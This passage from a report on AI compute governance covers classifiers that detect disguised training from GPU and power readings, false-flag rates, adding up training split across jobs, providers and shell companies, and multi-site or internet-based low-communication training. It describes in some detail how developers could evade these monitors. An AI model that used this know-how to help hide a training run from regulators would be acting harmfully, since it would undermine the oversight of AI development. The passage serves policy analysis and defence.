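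Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four methods. When they withheld one method at a time from the classifier's training, it still caught at least 99% of the runs for three of the methods. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, and adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures.

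Rahman and Tajdari found that measuring power from outside a computer can also help reveal disguised workloads. They plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug, a wall socket adaptor that records electricity use, and compared its readings with those of the GPU. In ordinary work, the two rose and fell together almost watt for watt. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder, which the GPU readings did not show. Everything in the computer except the GPU then drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts in ordinary work.

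An inspector has to weigh these benefits against the need to install a probe on each GPU and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip. They also recorded inference only while the model was reading prompts, so their results do not show how well the probe recognises the writing of answers.

### When few GPUs are training

Even with 98.2% accuracy, most of the classifier's flags can be wrong if few GPUs are training. For example, if 100 of a site's 10,000 GPUs were training, a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would correctly flag 99 of them. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, or 303 GPUs, so only about a quarter of its 402 flags would be correct.

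| Share of the 10,000 GPUs that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

At a developer's main research site, where training is common, nearly every flag would be correct. False flags become a problem at a site that the operator has declared as inference only, which is where an inspector would most want to find hidden training. If the monitor classified every 30-second stretch separately, the 9,900 GPUs running inference would produce about 870,000 false flags a day.

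The true false-alarm rate for ordinary work may be lower than 3.06%. That figure comes from a classifier that also had to detect disguised training, which made up nearly half of the training runs. When Rahman and Tajdari tested undisguised work on types of GPU that the classifier had been trained on, it made no mistakes. But the test included only 537 runs of inference and other work, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.5%. At that rate, a third of the flags would be false when 1% of GPUs are training.

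Judging whole jobs instead of single GPUs can help. If errors were random, the classifier would flag about 31 GPUs in a service running only inference on 1,024 GPUs and about 1,013 in a training job of the same size, so the monitor could easily tell them apart. But errors are unlikely to be entirely random. If a service runs only a kind of inference that resembles training, the classifier may flag every GPU in it, and repeating the test will give the same wrong answer.

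A different kind of evidence is more useful in that case. Suppose the monitor also checks whether the flagged machines exchange gradients. If this test confirms 95% of the real training and wrongly confirms 1% of the rest (assumed figures), 94 correct flags and three false ones would remain. The benefit depends on the two tests failing for different reasons, which is plausible because one measures activity inside the chip and the other measures traffic between machines.

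Because the classifier gives a probability of training, the monitor can also adjust how readily it raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would want fewer to avoid disturbing paying customers. In either case, a flag from GPU readings is a reason to look at the traffic or ask the operator for records, but is too weak on its own to support an accusation.

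### Work that mixes the two

In reinforcement learning, a large share of the work is inference, in which the model produces answers to learn from. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) distinguishes two ways of combining this inference with training, which updates the model. In one, the same GPUs alternate between the two tasks. In the other, separate groups of GPUs do them at the same time, and the training GPUs repeatedly send the updated model to the inference GPUs.

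When one group of machines generates answers and another trains the model on them, the first group looks like an inference service from the outside. A monitor that classifies each machine by its GPU readings will therefore count only the second group as training. The repeated transfers of new parameters from the training machines to the generating machines could link the two groups. An ordinary inference service reloads its model only occasionally, whereas these transfers recur throughout the run and always go in the same direction.

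New methods are weakening that sign. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the machines running inference store each parameter as a rounded 16-bit number, so the trainer can skip sending any change too small to alter the rounded value. In tests, a similar method, *SparseRL-Sync*, reduced the data sent by a factor of 32 to 54, or up to about 100 after compression, without affecting the training.

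For a 70-billion-parameter model, that reduces each delivery from 140 GB to about 1.4 GB. If the trainer sent one every five minutes, an assumed interval, each copy of the model would receive about 5 MB/s on average instead of 470 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 64-GPU inference group's tokens amount to about 1.3 MB/s. The deliveries would then be only about four times as large as the token traffic, a difference a monitor could easily miss in a busy network. If there were several groups of trainers, they would still exchange gradients with one another.

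*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inference to produce high-quality training data could come to dominate the cost of training. If this inference accounts for most of the computation, a monitor that relied on the traffic gap would measure only a small part of what California's law, for example, requires developers to count.

*Partial fine-tuning* adapts a finished model by adjusting a small number of its parameters, most commonly with a method called LoRA. Adjusting 1% of the parameters in an eight-billion-parameter model would produce about 160 MB of gradients a step, compared with 16 GB for adjusting all of them. Much of this work fits on a single GPU and sends no gradients over a network. Detection from GPU readings and power traces worked well on ordinary LoRA runs. Disguised LoRA runs had the lowest detection rates in both studies because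 their parameter updates are so brief. The rates were 43% for Rahman and Tajdari, and 48% to 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp before they added the extra rule.

Missing a fine-tuning job is often less serious than missing a training run. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation would do about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day, so they would need more than a month to reach the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty requires approval. A missed job matters more when the rule counts every stage of a model's development, or when small jobs are part of one larger effort.

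Job size also matters for research experiments. Konishi and colleagues describe how one project used their 800-GPU cluster to continue training existing language models, fine-tune them and evaluate the results. Small jobs were the most numerous, but a few large ones took most of the GPU time. Over time, the project's usage shifted from large jobs to medium-sized ones. A classifier might correctly label hundreds of these jobs as training, but an inspector would still not know whether any of them broke a rule. The inspector would also need an estimate of each job's computation and some way to connect jobs that contribute to the same model.

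The cluster's designers also planned for up to 100 servers to generate data while two or three large training jobs ran. From the outside, generating data would probably look like inference, although the preamble to the EU's law counts generating synthetic training data towards a model's total training compute.

Scientific simulation can also be mistaken for training, because its traffic is similarly heavy, regular and two-way. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere among many GPUs, which exchange results with their neighbours after each step of simulated time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test any such program. Rahman and Tajdari's 185 other runs included 65 of scientific computing, and Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI workloads were mostly single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. Neither study shows how a full simulation on hundreds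 of GPUs would look.

Mistaking a simulation for training would also distort the FLOP estimate. Many simulations use 64-bit numbers, which GPUs process much more slowly than the 16-bit numbers common in AI. Konishi and colleagues' H100s each performed 43 trillion operations a second on a standard 64-bit benchmark, and about half a trillion on another that depends more on memory and communication. A monitor that assumed the GPUs were training at 40% of their 16-bit peak would overestimate the computation by a factor of nine in the first case and nearly 800 in the second. Readings of how much 64-bit arithmetic the GPUs perform would usually reveal the error. Without them, the monitor would have to ask what program was running.

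## Adding up work split across jobs, accounts and providers

Even a perfect classifier would classify each job separately, whereas a legal threshold covers all the computation that goes into a model. Developers often divide that computation for ordinary reasons, such as a hardware failure or a change of settings partway through. They could also divide it so that no single job reaches the threshold. Seferis and Fist call splitting or altering work to avoid regulation *compute structuring*, by analogy with banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers make several smaller deposits. Banks counter this by adding up the cash that one person deposits in a day.

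An overseer would have to add up jobs the way a bank adds up deposits, but with less information. A bank knows the exact size of every deposit, whereas an overseer would have only an estimate of the computation in each job. The jobs behind one model may also run for months at several companies.

The simplest way to split a training run is to run it as consecutive jobs. Each job trains the model part of the way and saves it, and the next continues from there, perhaps under another account or provider. Seferis and Fist consider this the most economical form because the training itself hardly changes. The jobs can also run side by side, each training its own copy of the model on different data and occasionally exchanging updates with the others. Developers can also disguise training as inference or a scientific simulation.

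### How the method works

Seferis and Fist propose a method that uses records most providers already have. The provider checks who the customer is and asks what each job is for. Any job the customer declares as training counts as training. For other jobs, the provider works out the most computation the job could do, its speed in FLOP per second, and the bandwidth between its servers, and compares each figure with a limit. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training". The provider excludes jobs that are below all three.

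The compute limit is far below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴, so that the provider does not filter out pieces as small as a hundredth of a reportable run. They set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model without passing it would take three to four years. The bandwidth limit matches the speed of the fastest links between GPUs. If the provider uses link capacity rather than traffic, most jobs that span several servers in a modern AI cluster will pass this limit.

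Next, for each customer, the provider adds up the computation of the jobs it has kept that follow one another. It also adds up jobs that run at the same time, but only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. A last check combines the two methods for runs split into both successive and simultaneous jobs. If a total passes the legal threshold, or a combined speed passes the speed limit, the customer goes to inspection.

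The published version needs two changes to be practical. It tests every possible combination of jobs, and 30 jobs have more than a billion combinations. A provider can instead add up all the eligible jobs first, since no smaller group can have a larger total, and check smaller groups only if that sum is too high. The published version also lists only running or booked jobs. To catch a run that a customer submits one piece at a time, the provider would have to keep finished jobs on the list too.

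### Five jobs in a row

Suppose a customer in the EU runs five successive jobs on the example's 1,024 Rubin GPUs. Each job does 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and takes about three weeks at 40% utilisation. A provider that screens out jobs below a hundredth of the threshold, or 10²³ FLOP, would keep all five.

| After job | Total at 40% utilisation | Upper bound from the rental alone |
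|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The actual total passes the threshold early in the fourth job, on about day 71. A provider that has only rental records has to assume the hardware ran at full speed, so it would flag the customer during the second job, on about day 28. If the customer books all five jobs in advance, the provider can flag the customer before the first job starts.

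A total above the threshold does not prove that the customer broke a rule, because the five jobs could have trained five separate models. The provider can look for signs that one job continued training another's model, such as the same grid of copies and stages and nearly the same step time. A continued job must also start by loading the model the previous job saved. If the two jobs run at different providers, the saved model leaves one site and enters the other, so both providers' boundary meters would count it.

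The transfer is easy to miss, however. A 70-billion-parameter model is only 140 GB, although a saved training state is larger. By nacicankaya's estimate, 256 H100s serving users would send 140 GB in about 24 minutes. Two transfers of the same size at about the same time would be a good reason to ask questions, but weak proof on their own.

The sum also leaves out computation done by someone else, such as the training of a published model. A customer who starts from such a model needs only small jobs to change it. Seferis and Fist acknowledge this gap and cite research showing that removing a published model's safety training can be easy and cheap.

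### Why speed matters, and whom the limit catches

A compute total is of little use to a provider that sees only part of a run. If a customer rented 16,384 H100s from one company for three days and then moved elsewhere, the GPUs would do 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, less than half the EU threshold. At that rate, they would reach the threshold in about a week. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total.

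The difficulty is that the speed limit has to be low. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over three and a half years, or about 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, averages 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. An H100 can do 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so the limit equals about 900 H100s at full speed. The table applies the same rule to lower thresholds.

| Training total | Speed limit (FLOP a second) | H100s at full speed | Rubin GPUs at full speed |
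|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | about 900 | about 230 |
| 10²⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁶ | about 90 | about 23 |
| 10²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | about 9 | about 2 |

Many ordinary customers rent more than this. A company that serves a chatbot from 1,024 H100s would exceed even the highest limit without training anything. A dozen H100 servers would be enough to exceed the EU threshold.

Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they would rather do some unnecessary inspections than miss a dangerous training run. They expect the burden to be modest, since only a few companies can afford frontier training, which they put at around $100 million a run. But the speed limit also affects customers with much smaller budgets. Buying 900 H100s would cost about $28 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for 16, and a customer can rent them for much less.

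Heim and colleagues are more cautious, warning that even a 5% error rate may be too high because of what could follow if a provider reports an innocent customer to a regulator. A provider could therefore check its traffic records and question the customer first, and refer only unresolved cases to the regulator. The number of unresolved cases is unknown, because Seferis and Fist did not run the method on real records. They note that public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training.

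The limit also depends on the assumption that developers want to finish models quickly. Seferis and Fist expect a developer to want a finished model within 18 months, and estimate that a typical run takes about 100 days. They reason that if avoiding detection takes three years or more, the model will be out of date by the time it is ready.

That works against a company competing at the frontier, but less well against someone who wants a particular dangerous capability and is willing to wait. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After three and a half years, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 2 × 10²⁴, and 900 H100s at full speed could train it in four weeks. They therefore want experts to revise the limits regularly. To keep up with that progress, the speed limit would have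 to fall to about 20 H100s, which would flag a large share of all AI customers.

### Jobs that run side by side

The speeds of simultaneous jobs add up, but the screening step tests each job's speed separately. A provider can correct this by applying the speed limit to the combined speed of a customer's simultaneous jobs before dropping any of them.

To decide which simultaneous jobs belong together, the provider also needs a threshold for the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of training steps, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.34 TB of gradients and a step every ten seconds for 100 days, each group would send about 1.2 million TB in ordinary training. Reducing that a thousandfold gives a threshold of about 1,200 TB.

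Traffic from low-communication training could fall above or below that limit. Seferis and Fist discuss experiments that cut traffic 500-fold, which would leave about 2,300 TB, enough to trigger the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a 10,000-fold cut as probably possible, which would leave about 120 TB. Lowering the limit enough to catch this would also flag honest services. For example, a prefill cluster that sends 170 Gb/s of cache to another site would pass 120 TB in an hour and a half. The provider could exclude such cases by checking the traffic's direction, since cache flows only one way.

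Seferis and Fist give three reasons why low-communication training is unlikely to defeat their method. Even if communication were cut a thousandfold, a frontier run would still exchange a lot of data. The exchanges would come at regular intervals, which makes them easier to recognise. And the experiments they cite used models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on four servers of eight GPUs each, so the technique might not work at a much larger scale.

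The total volume of data is the most convincing of these signs, because it does not depend on when the transfers happen. Regular timing is a weaker sign. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could vary the interval. It concludes that such training methods make side-by-side splitting significantly more feasible, though it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

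Seferis and Fist expect their method to fail only when the parts of a training run need to exchange almost no data. For instance, a developer might train the specialised sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model separately and join them at the end with some fine-tuning. The jobs would exchange too little data for the provider to add them together. Detection would be even harder if the run could be split into smaller parts, for example 100 jobs instead of ten. Researchers have tried this approach, but Seferis and Fist say the tests are not comparable to frontier training.

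The provider could add up all of a customer's simultaneous jobs, whether or not they exchange data. That would catch separately trained parts, but it would also flag every inference service that runs many independent copies of a model. Seferis and Fist suggest that governments should follow the research closely, and that chips able to certify what they have run may become necessary.

### Whether disguise defeats the sum

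According to Seferis and Fist, a customer cannot get a training job past the screening step by disguising it, because disguise can only add activity. The customer can run extra work alongside the training, but the training still needs its GPUs, running time and links. This is largely right for compute and speed, which the provider calculates from rental records that customers can hardly alter. It is less true of bandwidth, because low-communication training needs less of it.

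Customers who disguise training as other work are a much greater threat to the steps after screening than to screening itself, which does not depend on recognising what a job is doing. The limits flag so many legitimate services that someone has to sort through the flags, and a disguised job only has to look like one of those services. Rahman and Tajdari object that such disguise would defeat the whole defence, which overstates the danger to screening.

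Suppose the provider in the five-job example leaves out of the sum any job that its classifier labels as inference. It would then have to recognise at least four of the five jobs as training to reach 10²⁵. If it recognises each one 92.2% of the time, Rahman and Tajdari's average for unfamiliar disguises, it has a 95% chance of recognising at least four. The chance falls to 16% if it recognises each one 48% of the time, the low end of Gargiulo and Kulp's results for their most difficult disguise after training on other disguises but without the extra rule. At that lower rate, it would still have a 96% chance of recognising at least one of the jobs.

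These figures assume that the classifier's errors are independent. In practice, a disguise that works once would probably work on all five jobs. A provider that recognises one disguised job should therefore put the customer's other jobs back into the sum and examine them again. Classifiers can also improve with training. Gargiulo and Kulp's caught only 30–74% of the runs that used the most difficult disguise before they trained it on other disguises.

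### Sharing reports between providers

Heim and colleagues think a provider could detect a run split among its own data centres fairly easily, because it holds all the records. When a run is split among different companies, no single company can add up the pieces. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this kind of splitting among the ways customers might defeat workload classification. Seferis and Fist want providers to report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names. Every provider would have to use the same identifier for the same customer, or nobody could calculate the totals.

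Adding up split work conflicts with one of the privacy safeguards that Heim and colleagues propose, under which providers would report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Each piece of a split run may look innocent, in which case providers would not report it. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers exchange information in a form that protects privacy, and warn that sharing details of customers' training runs could raise antitrust problems. Adding up the work requires only a short record of each job, with the customer's identifier, the type and number of GPUs, the dates, and the volume of data exchanged with other sites.

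GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* also recommends monitoring use below the reporting threshold. One reason is structuring. Another is that a rival country could rent foreign machines for many small tasks and free its own chips for training. Adding up the rented work would not reveal that training, because it would run on the country's own chips.

The method also depends on knowing who the customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warns that developers could use shell companies to hide an account's ultimate owner. Two shell companies would have different identifiers, so the provider would not add their jobs together. Heim and colleagues point to the extra checks that banks make on high-risk customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on their real owners. Such checks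 are practical for a few dozen very large customers, but hardly for everyone who rents 900 GPUs. Network traffic could link some accounts without an identity check. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests monitoring how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which internet addresses, but says this would probably be difficult unless providers share information.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training, which would make it manageable for them to share information. Heim and colleagues argue that if a threshold is set just above the computation used to train the largest existing models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each piece below the threshold.

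Both arguments are weaker when the threshold is lower or the total exceeds it by less. The five jobs in the example total only 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so splitting them between two providers would be enough to keep each share below the EU threshold. A piece of that size also doesn't need one of the largest providers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a report that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100 running at 40% utilisation, together they would do 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. The Carnegie Endowment describes this kind of cloud access as largely unregulated, and a reporting scheme that left out such data centres would miss any pieces that ran there.

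### When one owner has all the machines

Better reports would not help if one owner had all the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a country under inspection is effectively a single customer that can split a large job into small ones that look harmless. The same is true of a company that trains models in its own data centres.

If an inspector treats all of a country's jobs as one effort, adding them up gives the same answer whatever the machines are doing. A country with 100,000 H100s running at full speed could reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours, or about six times a week. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. At 40% utilisation, one of these sites would take 58 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but all 20 together would take less than three.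 According to the paper, a state could easily afford to split a run this way, even if it cost 30% more than training in one place.

An inspector can instead have the operator account for its chips' use until too few unexplained GPU-hours remain for a prohibited run. An operator with 100,000 H100s has 72 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million at 40% utilisation, so the operator would have to account for more than 90% of the time. For the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure is 99%. Unexplained hours also accumulate, so if the operator left 5% unexplained every month, there would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP after two months.

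A truthful declaration can still understate the computation done, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In one example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips have done 1.5 × 10²⁵. The inspector then has to work out whether the difference was repetition or a second job. Subtracting declared from actual computation also covers only the machines that the inspector knows about.

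## Work spread over distant or unregistered sites

An inspector who checks one data centre can miss most of a training run even when nobody is hiding anything, because large developers now run single jobs across several sites. Smaller groups train models over the ordinary internet, on machines that no regulator has listed. A developer who wanted to avoid notice could use the same methods.

### One run in several data centres

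The main reason for spreading a run across sites is electricity. Clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs can need more power, cooling and space than a single site can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Google was early to spread its training. The head of its cloud business told the trade publication DCD that it trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, at multiple sites, each with multiple clusters.

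In November 2025 Microsoft unveiled a data centre near Atlanta that it had connected to a sister site in Wisconsin and to its earlier AI supercomputers (Microsoft, *Infinite scale*, 2025). The two sites are roughly 700 miles apart and share a dedicated network, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. A Microsoft manager calls the result "a network of sites supporting that one job" in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Meta is joining many buildings in New Albany, Ohio, into a cluster called Prometheus, which is due to reach about a million GPUs and a gigawatt of power. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that Meta has already used the first stage to train its Muse models.

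Smaller companies can buy the same arrangement. DriveNets (2026), a networking vendor, announced in July that it had joined two sites of the cloud company WhiteFiber, 52 miles apart, into one cluster with 111.2 terabits per second between them. Training can also work over longer distances: NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across data centres with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds and kept over 96% of single-site efficiency. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a run using several gigawatts could span dozens of sites thousands of kilometres apart without adding much to training time or construction costs.

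A monitor at one of these sites could undercount a job's compute. Suppose the operator of the 1,024-GPU example job split its 16 pipelines evenly between two cities. The job would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 71 days, but a monitor at either site would count only 512 GPUs and half the FLOP.

If a training job were split between two sites, a meter on one site's long-distance links would give the monitor a strong hint that the job continued elsewhere. In ordinary training, each site would have to send the other its combined gradients at every step, which is 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. With three-second steps, that is about 370 Gb/s in each direction, nearly 500 times nacicankaya's estimate of the user traffic from 256 H100s. The meter would not show how many GPUs were at the other end, so the monitor would also need the other site's records. Getting them would be simple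 if one company ran both sites in one country, but would require diplomacy if the sites were in different countries. An internet provider would see none of this traffic if it ran over a private network like Microsoft's.

Undercounting matters less at the largest sites, because each can cross the thresholds alone. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could train at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second, using 8-bit numbers. At that speed it would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in four days.

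### Training that rarely synchronises

Few places have links that can carry 370 Gb/s to another city. Low-communication training removes most of that requirement. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023.

In DiLoCo, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, then works out how far its parameters have moved from the shared starting point. The groups average these movements:

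Δ = (1/M) × [(θ₀ − θ₁) + (θ₀ − θ₂) + … + (θ₀ − θ_M)]

Here M is the number of groups, θ₀ is the shared set of parameters at the start of the round, and θ₁ to θ_M are the groups' parameters at the end of it. A second optimiser, the program that turns corrections into new parameters, applies Δ to the shared model, and every group starts the next round from the result. Groups that synchronise every 500 steps send one five-hundredth of the data they would send if they synchronised every step. Epoch AI reports that 500 steps caused only a small loss of quality in the original tests. But the groups' copies of the model drift apart between rounds, and the loss grows with the number of copies. Going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training computation.

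DiLoCo still sends its data in large bursts, which a monitor can spot. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the model into fragments and synchronises each at a different time while training continues. It sends the same total volume, but in a fairly steady flow. A monitor may then see no spikes and would have to rely on hourly totals.

Other techniques shrink the data itself. Groups can send each number with fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. Epoch AI estimates that the methods in the Streaming DiLoCo work together cut the data sent by about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training.

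The 2026 version lets groups train without waiting for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program, running on ordinary processors, that collects fragments from whichever groups are ready and leaves out the rest. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a cluster split into eight independent groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for conventional training that could drop failed machines and carry on. The models in these experiments had at most nine billion parameters, and the failures were simulated.

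Google has also tried the method between real sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary training.

These changes make it harder to identify which sites are part of a run. Groups can join for a few days when chips are free and then leave, so a list of sites from one week may be wrong the next. One run can mix old and new generations of chips, so a shared chip type is no longer a reliable sign that two sites are part of the same run. Closing one site would not stop work at the others.

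### How large these runs have become

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest training run over the ordinary internet, by total computation. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how at least 70 participants, free to join and leave, trained the 72-billion-parameter model together. Each participant trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed 146-fold, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. On several benchmarks the model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text.

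Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the level the draft treaty would ban. Each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which have roughly the capacity of 18 H100s, so every participant would have had to register under the treaty, whose limit is 16 H100s.

Some developers have since claimed larger models, but a model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation its training used. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, before Covenant-72B, and says it is now retraining the model in public. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a 100-billion-parameter run on 48 GPUs in five American data centres. The developers stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so it used less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's computation.

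A smaller run may matter more to a regulator. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each machine held only one slice of the model, so no participant ever had all of it. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Under the draft treaty, a run that size would need an inspector's approval, but a consumer GPU is far too small to need registering.

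| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B, over the internet | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-8B, over the internet | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one cluster | 405 billion | – | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
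| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | Not public | – | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition in the summer of 2026 that trained a model without synchronising participants' training. Participants took the best model so far, trained it further on their own machines and submitted the result. A submission replaced the best model only if it made measurably better predictions, which happened 203 times. The organisers set no training time or hardware, so the total computation is unknown. A monitor would have found no gradient traffic between participants. It could only have noticed people downloading and uploading whole models, a pattern similar to that of successive jobs in a run split over time.

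Reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines, because most of them only need to produce answers. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines contributed answers for training a 32-billion-parameter model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argues that governments should still be able to track who trains frontier models, but that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder.

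Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that small networks can gather enough chips this decade.

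A network could stay far behind the frontier and still cross a legal threshold. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second while simulating proteins. An AI network with the same speed would pass the EU threshold in about seven weeks. Such projects advertise for participants, so a regulator could easily find them. It would be harder to decide who had to file the required report if hundreds of strangers had trained the model and no single participant ran all the machines.

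### What unregistered hardware could do

Rahman, who works at the institute that drafted the treaty, examined the case of a well-funded developer who wants to hide. The developer keeps the hardware at every site below 16 H100-equivalents, the lowest registration threshold anyone has proposed. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s), the speed of an ordinary home connection. The authorities watch power use, satellite images and internet traffic, and inspect suspicious buildings.

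Rahman's simulator multiplies the number of operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1. The result is the amount of computation that would do the same work in a single data centre. Synchronising infrequently loses 2% to 10% of the computation, and compressing the updates loses about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart, which leaves between 15% and 90% of the computation useful. Efficiency falls further if sites have to share one copy of the model.

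A second adjustment accounts for memory, because a small site can hold only a fairly small model, and beyond some point more training improves a small model very little. The last column of the table shows the amount of well-planned training in one data centre that would produce an equally good model.

| Useful computation | Where the threshold applies | Cost of the hardware | Computation for an equally good model in one data centre |
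|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The cost rises more than a hundredfold between the last two rows, and the resulting model is only about as good as one trained with a fifth of the computation in a normal cluster. At 10²⁵, Rahman finds that scattering the hardware roughly triples the cost. Legal thresholds count all the operations a run performs, including those wasted on poor coordination, so a scattered run would cross the EU and California thresholds well before it had done the useful computation in the table.

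The prices also depend on a long training time. Rahman allows 740 days, using a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

Run length is limited because a developer who starts later will overtake one who started early if chips, methods and budgets improve quickly. With today's growth rates, the formula gives a limit of about four and a half months. The two-year figure assumes that the treaty is in force and has slowed progress by more than 75%. A developer avoiding only the EU's or California's rules would face today's pace of progress, and would need more than five times the hardware to finish in time. Rahman considers the conclusion safe even with a six-month limit. It holds if the developer buys more machines, but the cheapest set-up would do only a quarter as much work in six months as in two years.

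The simulator's efficiency factors come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. Rahman extrapolates from these by 10 to 300 times in model size and up to 250 times in the number of copies. Covenant-72B offered a partial check. It compressed its updates about nine times more than the simulator had originally assumed, with negligible loss, so Rahman raised the assumption. Rahman also makes the optimistic assumptions that fresh training data is unlimited and that late or broken machines cause no delays. The estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP is the most believable, since Covenant-72B reached half that with larger sites. The figure for 10²⁶ is closer to a guess, and Rahman says precise values become substantially uncertain above that scale.

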